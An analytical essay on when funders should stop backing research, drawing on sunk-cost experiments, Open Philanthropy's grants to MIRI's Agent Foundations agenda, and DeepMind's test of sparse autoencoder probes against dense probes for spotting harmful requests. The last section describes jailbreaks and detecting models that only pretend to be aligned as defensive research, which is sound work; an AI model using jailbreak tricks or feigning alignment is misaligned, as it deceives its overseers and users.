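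This finding reflects better on sponsors than Staw's does. An optimist can rationally wait much longer than a sceptic, so her patience may look like escalation from outside even if she has updated correctly on every year without results. The estimates that both sides wrote down at the start would help to distinguish rational patience from escalation. If the sponsor is now much more confident in the agenda than her original estimates imply, and no result explains the difference, she is probably escalating.

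Sometimes everyone involved knows that a project is a mistake. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* gives the example of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, which the British government privately regarded as a commercial disaster. Political and legal obstacles kept both governments from withdrawing, so training sponsors to think more clearly would not have helped.

### Which remedies work

Teaching people about sunk costs seems to achieve very little. Arkes and Blumer asked 181 students to imagine they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of the students who had covered sunk costs in an economics course that term, 33% chose the more expensive trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never studied economics.

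*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested stronger measures on senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing. Better information did not reduce it much, and neither did asking them to set and commit to their own stopping rule at launch. The two measures that worked best were committing them to a stopping rule that was already fixed and giving the withdrawal decision to somebody new. The new decision-maker did slightly better than the fixed rule, but no measure removed the bias completely.

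The failure of self-set rules is the most important of these results for a funder. Boulding and colleagues' result suggests that a sponsor who sets her own kill criterion will find it fairly easy to disregard later. Someone else should therefore set the criterion after consulting the researchers and the sponsor, who knows the agenda best. The sponsor should need that person's agreement to change it.

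*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to reduce people's commitment to a losing course of action. Setting minimum targets in advance helped, as did making a bad outcome less personally threatening and judging people on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. A minimum target resembles a kill criterion, and a foundation can use the other two measures to make stopping easier for the sponsor.

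The evidence for judging people on their decision process has since weakened. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (2021), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but did not reproduce the effect. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability, but the replication as a whole still failed. There may be other good reasons not to punish a sponsor for a sensible bet that lost, but a foundation should not rely on judging her decision process to make her stop on time.

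Handing the decision to someone else also has limits. *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) reports mixed results. The business magazine strategy+business describes four experiments in which newcomers continued a predecessor's bad decisions if they felt connected to that person, even through something as small as a shared birthday. Successors in a small field usually have far more in common with their predecessors, and the sponsor may even have recruited them. DARPA's short terms for programme managers guarantee a new decision-maker, but don't ensure that this person is independent of the previous one.

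A formal trigger can also change what people report. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a bank that tried to remove the bias from its loan officers. Some of them evaded the new procedure, though it still seems to have been an improvement overall. If a foundation moves every agenda with a poor review to a new officer, sponsors have a reason to write more favorable reviews. A handover on a fixed date avoids this because the sponsor can't delay it with a generous review.

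These experiments share a weakness that matters a great deal for exploratory research. Their designers decide beforehand that the course of action is a losing one, so any measure that makes people quit more often counts as a success, even if it would make them abandon good projects as readily as bad ones. The experiments therefore show how to reduce false continuations but almost nothing about how many false stops the same measure would cause.

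### Quitting because the budget has run out

*Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (Heath, 1995) argues that past spending can also lead people to stop investing too soon. People set a mental budget for a purpose and track their spending against it. When the budget runs out, they stop, even if the next dollar would bring in more than it costs. In Heath's account, people escalate mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track what they have spent.

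Suppose the foundation sets aside $2 million for its theorem and has spent $1.9 million. The researchers have one case left to prove, which would cost $300,000 and which the foundation values at $1 million. Under the stopping rule, the foundation should pay, but the programme committee may well object that the project has already had its funding, which treats the $1.9 million spent as a reason to stop.

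Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, asked people who had made an initial investment whether to put in more, and did not find the usual bias towards continuing. According to Białek and colleagues, the same participants showed that bias in hypothetical stories but the opposite bias when they actually invested. Staw's experiment and the unfinished plane were both hypothetical, so they may exaggerate how often people carry on too long with real money. Guenzel's acquisitions, however, suggest that people do carry on too long with real money, and the executives he studied were spending shareholders' money, as a sponsor spends a donor's.

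A fixed grant budget therefore protects well against escalation but probably also causes Heath's error. The foundation could reduce that error by keeping a small reserve for projects that are close to a result. Requests should state only what work remains, what it will cost and who outside the group agrees that the project is nearly finished. The outside agreement is needed because every stalled group would otherwise apply.

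### When past spending is evidence

Past spending can also be evidence about whether a project will succeed. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that a rational investor can ignore the size of a past investment only in "the rather special case in which the hazard is exactly constant". The hazard is the chance that the project succeeds in the next period, given that it has not succeeded yet. If success usually comes after a certain amount of work, a group that has done most of that work is closer to it. But if the project was expected to be easy, the same spending without success suggests that it is less likely to succeed.

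Suppose an agenda has an even chance of being viable. If it is viable, the breakthrough is equally likely to come in any of the first ten years; otherwise it never comes. The chance of success in the first year is 5%. After eight years without a breakthrough, the probability that the agenda is viable has fallen from 50% to 17%. But if it is viable, the breakthrough must come in one of the two remaining years, so the chance of success in year nine is 8%. After year ten, it is zero. A funder who was right to pay for the first year should therefore pay the same price for the ninth, even though she now thinks the agenda will probably fail.

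With a constant rate of λ = 0.1 and the same even chance at the start, eight years without a breakthrough would instead reduce the yearly chance of success from about 5% to 3%. A funder who sees only the lack of a breakthrough can't tell the two situations apart. The funder also needs to know whether the researchers have a finite list of steps and have been completing it. A proof with nine of ten cases checked fits the first situation, as long as the tenth case is no harder than the others. Theorists often leave the hardest case until last, so the funder should ask whether they have done so here.

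McAfee and colleagues also point out that finishing old projects becomes more sensible as a deadline approaches, because there is less time to recover an investment in something new. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* adds that people tend to overrate new projects. A funder who overrates them and always switches to the most promising one may never finish any. In a field where each new agenda needs years of groundwork, this is a serious objection to reviewing every grant against the latest proposals.

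Past spending on a research agenda, even eight years of it, is a reason to keep funding the agenda only if someone can explain how it has made further progress cheaper or more likely.

### Goals that can move

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, identify a problem that better discipline alone may not solve. Managers often describe early research as an option, a small payment that gives them the right to invest more later. Stage gates rest on the same idea. The owner of a financial option can look up the price before letting it lapse, but the owner of a research project has to conclude that it has failed. That is hard to conclude if both the method and its intended use can change, because there is always another combination to try. A drug that does nothing for one disease might treat another, and no experiment can show that it is useless for everything.

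Companies can limit this by naming a product and a market in advance. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field can't do the same, because working out the right goal is part of their job. The group that failed to prove its theorem about self-modifying systems might propose a theorem about simpler agents, and later a better definition of what an agent is. Each proposal can be honest and even correct. But if sponsors start counting again each time a new goal replaces a missed one, no period without results will be long enough for them to end the agenda.

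When a group fails to reach one goal and proposes another, the sponsor should give the new goal somewhat lower odds than the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the group's method is sound, and each goal has a 40% chance of being within reach of a sound method. The first goal then has a 20% chance of being within reach. If it is, reaching it takes four years on average (λ = 0.25). After four years without a result, the group proposes a second goal. The failure lowers the chance that the method is sound from 50% to 43%, so the second goal should start at 17%, although the sponsor may want to give it 20% because nobody has tried it. If the pattern repeats every four years, the third goal starts at 14%, the fourth at 12% and the fifth at 10%.

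After sixteen years, a sponsor who resets her estimate after each missed goal is twice as optimistic as she should be. A critic who treats all sixteen years as one failed attempt at a single goal would put the chance of success below 1%, which is far too low if the goals were different. How much a missed goal should count depends on how much of the original doubt was about the method. The sponsor should therefore record doubts about the method separately from doubts about the goal before the work begins.

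Forbidding changes of goal would make projects easier to stop, but Adner and Levinthal recognise that it would also give up the opportunities a project discovers along the way. A funder can instead treat a changed goal as a new application. It records the old goal as missed, has the new one compete with proposals from other groups, and gives the decision to somebody who did not choose the original agenda. ARIA skipped the competition when it moved £18 million from machine learning to tooling. Under this procedure, a productive group would spend some weeks writing each time it learned that it was asking the wrong question, so a foundation might reserve it for changes that would alter what counts as success.

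## Open Philanthropy and MIRI: judging theory that few can assess

In 2016 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy published a condition for continuing to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose theoretical work it doubted. Over the next four years it awarded MIRI another $14.1 million without saying whether MIRI had met the condition. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, as Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* notes.

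MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Open Philanthropy credited it with writing in depth about aligning an AI system's goals with human values as early as 2001, when very few others gave the problem much attention.

### Reasoning about facts nobody has computed

MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda, first published in 2014, was an attempt to work out mathematically how a reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is smaller than the world around it and has to reason about itself. Much of the early work concerned logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could deduce given enough time.

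One of the reviewers in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. Nobody knows what it is, so a sensible person would put the chance that it is 7 at about one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because the digit follows from the definition of π, and the theory gives a probability of 1 to anything that follows logically and 0 to anything that contradicts it. The theory can represent uncertainty due to missing information, but not uncertainty due to limited computation. An AI system would face the same difficulty whenever it had to predict what a long program will do without running it.

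MIRI's researchers wanted probabilities that met two standards. "Inductive Coherence" addressed the first, that probabilities should respect logic, so the probabilities of two claims known to be incompatible should never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" addressed the second, that probabilities should reflect observed patterns. For example, after seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should find a 3 as likely as a 5 in some distant position, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. The simplest methods for meeting the two standards conflicted, but a later result called logical induction combined their advantages.

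Nobody at MIRI expected developers to build an AI from these algorithms. Nate Soares, its executive director, thought that people would need to understand in principle how a powerful system reasons before they could make it safe, and that the existing theory had basic gaps. MIRI later called this kind of work "deconfusion". Such work might be very valuable and still have no application for many years, so a funder can't judge it by whether anyone is using it.

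### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about reflection, the problem of a program that must check proofs about programs like itself, for example before it installs its own update. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the money would mostly pay for further hires.

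Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all active AI researchers, served as Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and two of them reviewed each of the four papers. They judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether the agenda would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, to judge whether the results were new, difficult and significant as computer science.

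The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews, but no outsider reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, including many conversations with MIRI staff. Finally, the advisers and three Open Philanthropy staff met for a full day.

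The advisers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They compared the five results together to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. This was a harsh comparison for an organization that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, though the five results were only part of its work.

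The advisers also doubted the agenda itself. Most did not think solving its problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. MIRI's leaders later ended the agenda because of a similar concern about time.

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticisms as reasonable. It replied that the two papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to logical induction, which it considered much more important.

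### What the reviewers could judge

Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to produce each result, and the published answers varied greatly by reviewer. For "Asymptotic Convergence", one reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another, who had also found gaps in the proof, thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, plus another month or two to write a correct proof. For the reflection paper, a reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

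Both advisers whose reviews of the reflection paper are public wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality. An adviser who thought "Inductive Coherence" would do little for safety added that they had very possibly misunderstood it. An outside professor found the same paper uninteresting and had much the same reaction to two or three other MIRI papers, which they had looked at "not very carefully".

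Some of the disagreement was about what counts as an achievement. The professor objected that the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" takes doubly exponential time. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, n = 10 requires more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. Soares (2016) answered in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that the standard theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so an algorithm that eventually finishes is progress. Both points are correct. To weigh them, a funder has to decide whether ideal theories help anyone build real systems, which a computer scientist's opinion of the proof doesn't settle.

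Soares thought two other disagreements explained most of the gap between MIRI and the advisers. He was more pessimistic than they were about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people build first. A qualified judge would therefore need to understand the mathematics, current machine learning and the long-term risks of AI, and very few people in 2016 understood all three.

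Christiano probably came closest. Open Philanthropy reported that he had thought about the relevant problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, which it suggested might reflect a deeper understanding. A less flattering explanation is that people who find a problem unpromising tend to leave it early, so those who know it best are mostly those who liked it. In a small field, the best-informed judge will also often have ties to the people under review. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, which was another reason Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff.

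### MIRI predicts the verdict

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, the grant's main investigator, asked Soares to predict their results. Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would find each paper good, middling or bad. He did not present these probabilities as carefully considered.

| Paper | Predicted good | Predicted middling | Predicted bad | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
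| Proof-producing reflection | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outsider much impressed |
| Asymptotic convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Gaps in the proof, little new |
| Optimal predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

MIRI correctly predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed, but it was wrong about the reflection paper. Soares had also expected nobody to find serious technical flaws, but he later agreed that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" was "a bit lax", and a colleague published the missing steps.

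MIRI added that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If this is true, an unfavourable review is only weak evidence against substantial progress. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of being impressed if MIRI has made substantial progress and a 10% chance if it has not. If the probability of substantial progress was 20% before the review, one unimpressed reviewer lowers it only to 18%, while one impressed reviewer raises it to 33%.

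The prediction came before the reviews, so it was more than an excuse for them. But a group that has made no progress could make the same prediction, so a funder who accepts it needs another test. Beckstead had invited Soares to propose one, but the published part of Soares's reply doesn't, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having.

In comments written before the reviews, MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that progress in AI safety mostly means greater conceptual clarity. He thought any technique that ended up in a safe AI would probably have a simple core, and a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Where MIRI's solutions looked difficult, he thought its researchers were still "flailing around". By that standard, difficulty is weak evidence for the reflection paper, and an easy proof is weak evidence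 against "Asymptotic Convergence". Yudkowsky may have been right, since some important ideas do look obvious afterwards. But useless ideas can look obvious too, so the funder still needs a way to tell them apart.

Soares acknowledged that it is very hard to convey the early intuitions behind a mathematical programme. He hoped that people could judge them more objectively as MIRI built up a record of solving or failing to solve the problems it chose. This is a reasonable test, but it takes years, and someone has to write down the problems at the start.

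### The condition for renewal

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The upper figure would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 for one year. Its reasons included uncertainty about its own assessment, the value of having more people and more varied ideas in the field, MIRI's earlier contributions, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

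It expected to renew the grant after a year and to make a deeper assessment after two. At that point MIRI would probably need at least one of the following:

- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that the Agent Foundations research was relevant
- impressive results from a newer agenda on machine learning, which MIRI had announced in May 2016
- new positive impact of some other kind

In the same explanation, Open Philanthropy also wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two to three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

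The first item was a good choice for a funder that couldn't assess the theory, because it made the researchers partly responsible for finding a way to show progress. The third item was much too broad to serve as a kill criterion, because a successful workshop or a few good recruits might satisfy it. Open Philanthropy also stated only what was likely, which left it free to do as it liked. It named no one to judge whether MIRI had met the condition.

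### One very positive review

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It explained that it had acted before the expected two years had passed largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody similarly qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

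Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' views. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

Whether one favourable review should outweigh so many unfavourable ones depends on how the funder found it. Suppose ten experts read the work, each with the same chances of being impressed as above, and exactly one is impressed. That outcome has a 27% chance if MIRI has made substantial progress and a 39% chance if it has not, so it lowers the funder's probability of substantial progress from 20% to 15%. A funder that keeps asking experts until one is impressed, and then counts only that expert's review, will nearly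 always find a reason to continue.

If the tenth expert is a better judge, with a 50% chance of being impressed by real progress and still only a 10% chance otherwise, the probability of real progress rises to 30%, even with nine unimpressed colleagues. The renewal was defensible if Open Philanthropy had good reason to think that this reviewer could recognise progress when the others couldn't. The earlier reviewers had also read different and weaker results, so their opinions shouldn't count fully against logical induction. Two or three more reviewers with similar qualifications would have made the case much stronger and cost very little compared with $3.75 million.

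### Sums set by a committee

A committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers set the amounts of the next two grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the members read material from several organisations, discussed it and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged their proposals.

| Year | Award | Period | Average per year | Main basis given |
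|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million | Reviews, and reasons other than the research |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million | One very positive review |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | $1.33 million | Committee's average |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | $3.85 million | Committee's average |

The 2019 award added to the 2017 award. The 2020 award and the second half of the 2019 award together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). That was nearly three times the amount Open Philanthropy had considered and refused in 2016.

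Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before, and used almost the same words in 2020. Neither explanation contains a new assessment of the research or mentions the reassessment planned for 2018.

If four members of a committee of five propose giving an organisation nothing and the fifth proposes $5 million, averaging the amounts gives it $1 million. This helps agendas that only a minority supports, whereas averaging reviewers' scores tends to reject proposals that divide reviewers. Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority decisions to leave room for individual judgement. But averaging amounts also makes it very difficult to stop funding an organisation, because the award reaches zero only if every member proposes zero.

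Open Philanthropy created the committee partly because it found it hard to understand each organisation well enough to oversee it properly, and it said it was doing less vetting than it would like. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. Such overestimates matter most where few people are qualified to judge the work, because other donors may treat a large grant as the expert opinion they lack. Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with two of its own teams in February 2022.

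### Whether MIRI met the condition

On a charitable reading, MIRI met the condition early. Logical induction was a stronger result than those in the 2016 papers, and an expert with the right background thought highly of it. Under the third item on the list, Open Philanthropy could also count MIRI's recruitment, workshops or influence on other researchers. The committee saw material that MIRI submitted privately and may have had good reasons that it didn't publish. Even a small chance of something extremely valuable can justify a grant.

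A critic would answer that a favourable opinion of logical induction's technical quality does not show that the agenda is relevant to AI safety. The case was also no easier to evaluate, since other people had to take the reviewer's word for it. The three-year award also committed money until about October 2020, so Open Philanthropy had no renewal to decide when the two-year assessment fell due. Between 2016 and 2020 the yearly average in the table rose almost eightfold, while MIRI published a smaller share of its research.

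The 2017 grant probably came close enough to the first item to count as a fair use of the condition. In 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy seems to have stopped using the condition, which depended on whether the evidence for the research had improved, and instead had a committee decide how much of a budget each organisation should get. A committee can divide a budget sensibly even when nobody has established whether the evidence has improved. The public explanations contain no evidence of escalation of commitment, and the move to a committee brought in new decision-makers, which is one of the better remedies for it.

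Open Philanthropy could have announced in 2019 that it no longer expected to resolve its doubts about the research, and stated its other reasons for funding MIRI. MIRI and its other donors would then have known which test still applied.

### The programme that few outsiders saw

By 2019 the grants were also paying for research that the 2016 reviewers had never examined. MIRI (2017) announced that it was exploring new research directions while continuing with Agent Foundations. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) described them in general terms. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts millions of numbers step by step to reduce errors, and it is hard to see how the resulting system works. MIRI wanted a new basis for powerful AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Its staff wrote experimental software to test their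 ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

The new work was closely related to Agent Foundations, but the two programmes had different methods and ended at different times.

| | Agent Foundations | The 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Mathematical theory | Theory tested with software |
| Publication | Papers and essays, though less after 2018 | Technical details mostly unpublished |
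| Published outside review | 2016, and one favourable opinion in 2017 | None |
| When MIRI stopped | 2024 | Late 2020 |

MIRI also decided in 2018 to stop sharing research unless it had a particular reason to. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that this policy covered its research overall, so even the published theory became an unreliable sample of its work. Secrecy can be a reasonable choice, since publishing a safety discovery may do harm if it would also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI had already checked that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

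Secrecy brings λ close to zero for outsiders, so they can infer almost nothing about the research from three quiet years. Soares admitted that, for now, even insiders had to judge progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He said many people at MIRI had long-term models of which short-term achievements would show progress. If MIRI had given those models to a trusted outsider in 2018, someone other than the researchers could have checked them two years later.

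Dewey and Christiano had assessed logical induction in 2016 while it was still secret, so a confidential review could also have worked for the 2017 programme. But the few people able to judge the programme would have had to keep its secrets, and Open Philanthropy would have had to ask other donors to trust a verdict whose reasons it couldn't publish.

### "Largely failed"

In his 2018 update, Soares was confident about the new work and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon." By December 2019, MIRI still thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

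Soares said MIRI abandoned the work partly because it was going too slowly. MIRI believed that AI of human level or beyond might arrive fairly soon, so it preferred to look for a plan that might still succeed in time. No outside funder forced the decision. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant to MIRI, and MIRI spent more than $7.4 million that year.

Soares could not say whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was hard or because the theory was wrong. If the execution was poor, a better team could succeed with the same theory. If the problem was hard, the theory might still work with more time. If the theory was wrong, further attempts would waste money. Some staff stayed to try to rescue the work, and many people at MIRI still had some hope for the theory.

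Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because MIRI kept the technical details private. DARPA asks its MATHBAC teams for a mathematical account of why an approach failed, and one from MIRI would have been valuable. MIRI might have struggled to write it, because it may not have known why its approach failed. But even a list of what the team had tried, shared in confidence with a few researchers, could save a successor from repeating the same attempts.

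The 2020 grant shows what a kill criterion might have changed. When the committee set the amount, MIRI had recently said publicly that the programme's concrete results were disappointing. A written criterion would have required the committee to ask what MIRI had expected to achieve by then and how far short it had fallen. The committee might still have approved the grant, because MIRI was doing other work, but it could have offered one year of funding instead of two while MIRI reconsidered its plans.

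### Money for the whole organisation

All of the later grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend them as it thought best, and it was hard for Open Philanthropy to stop funding a particular programme. The 2016 condition mainly concerned Agent Foundations and the machine learning agenda, but by 2020 the 2017 programme had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. Even a thorough reassessment of Agent Foundations would have revealed little about much of the work the grants funded.

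Open Philanthropy could have restricted its grants to one agenda, but a grantee can often offset such a restriction by moving its other funds. Suppose MIRI has a budget of $6 million and already plans to spend $3 million on theory. If a funder gives it $2 million for theory alone, MIRI can spend that grant on theory and move $2 million from other donors to secret software experiments. The restriction changes MIRI's spending only if the grant is larger than what MIRI would have spent on theory anyway.

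General support probably made it easier for MIRI to stop its 2017 programme. MIRI's funding did not depend on the programme, so Soares could write that the work had largely failed without ending anybody's grant. A group with a single restricted grant would have had a strong reason to report slow progress instead. This fits Manso's argument for committing to a second round, since MIRI had secure funding for the following year when it admitted the failure. One case can't show that the funding caused the candour, especially since MIRI's leaders were unusually willing to be pessimistic in public.

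A funder that gives general support therefore has to rely on the recipient to close its failing programmes. It can still ask for a private list of those programmes that states what results each should reach and who at the organisation will decide whether to close it. At renewal, the funder can check whether the organisation followed its own rules, even if it can't judge the research. MIRI's 2020 decision would have counted in MIRI's favour under this test, even though the research MIRI ended had failed.

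### The end of the Agent Foundations team

Agent Foundations research continued after 2020, and MIRI highlighted new public work by Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel in the same update that announced the other programme's failure. But MIRI had begun to reduce its alignment research overall. By 2023 it was turning to policy and public communication, and MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly" to prevent disaster. Its new aim was to persuade governments to suspend development of the most advanced AI.

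MIRI announced in mid-2024 that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and, in MIRI's word, "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. The two people with the most reason to defend the agenda had therefore lost faith in it, the opposite of what escalation of commitment would predict. MIRI cited no failed theorem or missed milestone. A staff member commented on the announcement that the leaders lacked enough combined hope in the agenda to keep supporting it, but that he still considered its existence good on balance.

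MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, so lack of money doesn't explain the decision. Reserves of this size would also have weakened any attempt by a funder to stop the agenda earlier, because MIRI could have kept the team going for some time if Open Philanthropy had refused to renew.

MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with separate, restricted funds. They decided against both. One person who initially opposed the separation came to think the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and let them raise their own money. The decision took months, and Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that it had consumed much of his research time in the first half of the year.

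Another commenter saw a contradiction in the new strategy. If governments halted AI development, as MIRI wanted, slow research would have more time, so somebody should be doing it. This objection is stronger the more likely a halt is. The slow agenda in the earlier example (λ = 0.05), if viable, had a 22% chance of delivering before a five-year cut-off. A 10% chance of a halt that adds twenty years raises this only to 27%, but a 50% chance raises it to 47%.

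MIRI's leaders could drop the theory without contradicting themselves if they thought a halt was necessary but unlikely. The more they expected their campaign to succeed, the stronger the case for continuing to fund the theorists, at MIRI or elsewhere. The staff member who replied said MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would consider projects valuable mainly if a halt happened, so the leaders' doubts were about Agent Foundations in particular. MIRI had not published a test that the agenda could have passed to change the leaders' minds.

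## Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders: a test against a simple rival

In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported the kind of test that MIRI's leaders had not set for Agent Foundations. The team had compared sparse autoencoders, its favoured method, with a much simpler method on a practical task. The simpler method performed better, and the team stopped trying to improve sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024.

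The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from the computations inside it. An interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes the field's growth in about five years from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Sparse autoencoders were among the field's most popular tools. If DeepMind was wrong to stop, other groups would probably carry on and expose the mistake, a protection that an agenda with four researchers and one funder doesn't have.

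### How the two methods work

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it changes from layer to layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small, openly available Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers. A single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the list directly reveals very little.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one, often with tens of thousands of entries, and keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given text. Researchers call each entry a feature. They read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what the texts share, such as protest or the Byzantine Empire. If h is the original list, the autoencoder approximates it as

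ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is the pattern of activations that the feature adds, and b is a constant. Training looks for features that minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·S(z)

The first term is the copying error. S(z) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and α sets its weight. Neither term measures whether the features match concepts the model uses, and nobody has a list of those concepts to check against.

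A linear probe is much simpler than an autoencoder. Researchers collect texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. A probe detects only the concept chosen beforehand, whereas an autoencoder produces thousands of features without anyone specifying what to look for. A dense probe uses every activation, while a sparse probe, in this test, uses one or a few of the autoencoder's features.

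### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something new possible. The researchers wanted a task that they could measure objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which autoencoders might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with a jailbreak, which is text designed to trick a model into complying.

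The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and used another 1,014 to check them during development. The main test used 3,850 new examples from other collections, including two jailbreaks absent from the earlier data. Some requests looked harmful because they quoted a dangerous request, but they asked only for something innocent, such as synonyms for its key words.

The researchers expected sparse probes to do better on these. A dense probe can learn accidental patterns in the training examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts, such as danger or violence, should be less able to.

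They took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model than the one above. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| About 20 features | Near-perfect | Distinctly worse than dense |
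| One feature | Could not fit the training examples | Worse than dense |

The sparse probes did well on familiar requests but worse on unfamiliar ones, where they had been predicted to have the advantage.

The team suspected that its autoencoders had done poorly because it had trained them on general text instead of real conversations with the model. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new ones from scratch on conversations worked no better. The result is more convincing because the team tried to improve its own method before judging it.

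The researchers also trained a linear probe on ĥ, the autoencoder's copy of the activations. The autoencoders were discarding information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar requests. Using the copy lowered the probe's score by only about 0.002 on familiar test requests, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar requests, the probe on the original activations ranked at most about one pair in 1,000 wrongly, compared with about one in 20 for the probe on the copy. Fine-tuning reduced the 0.048 drop only to 0.039.

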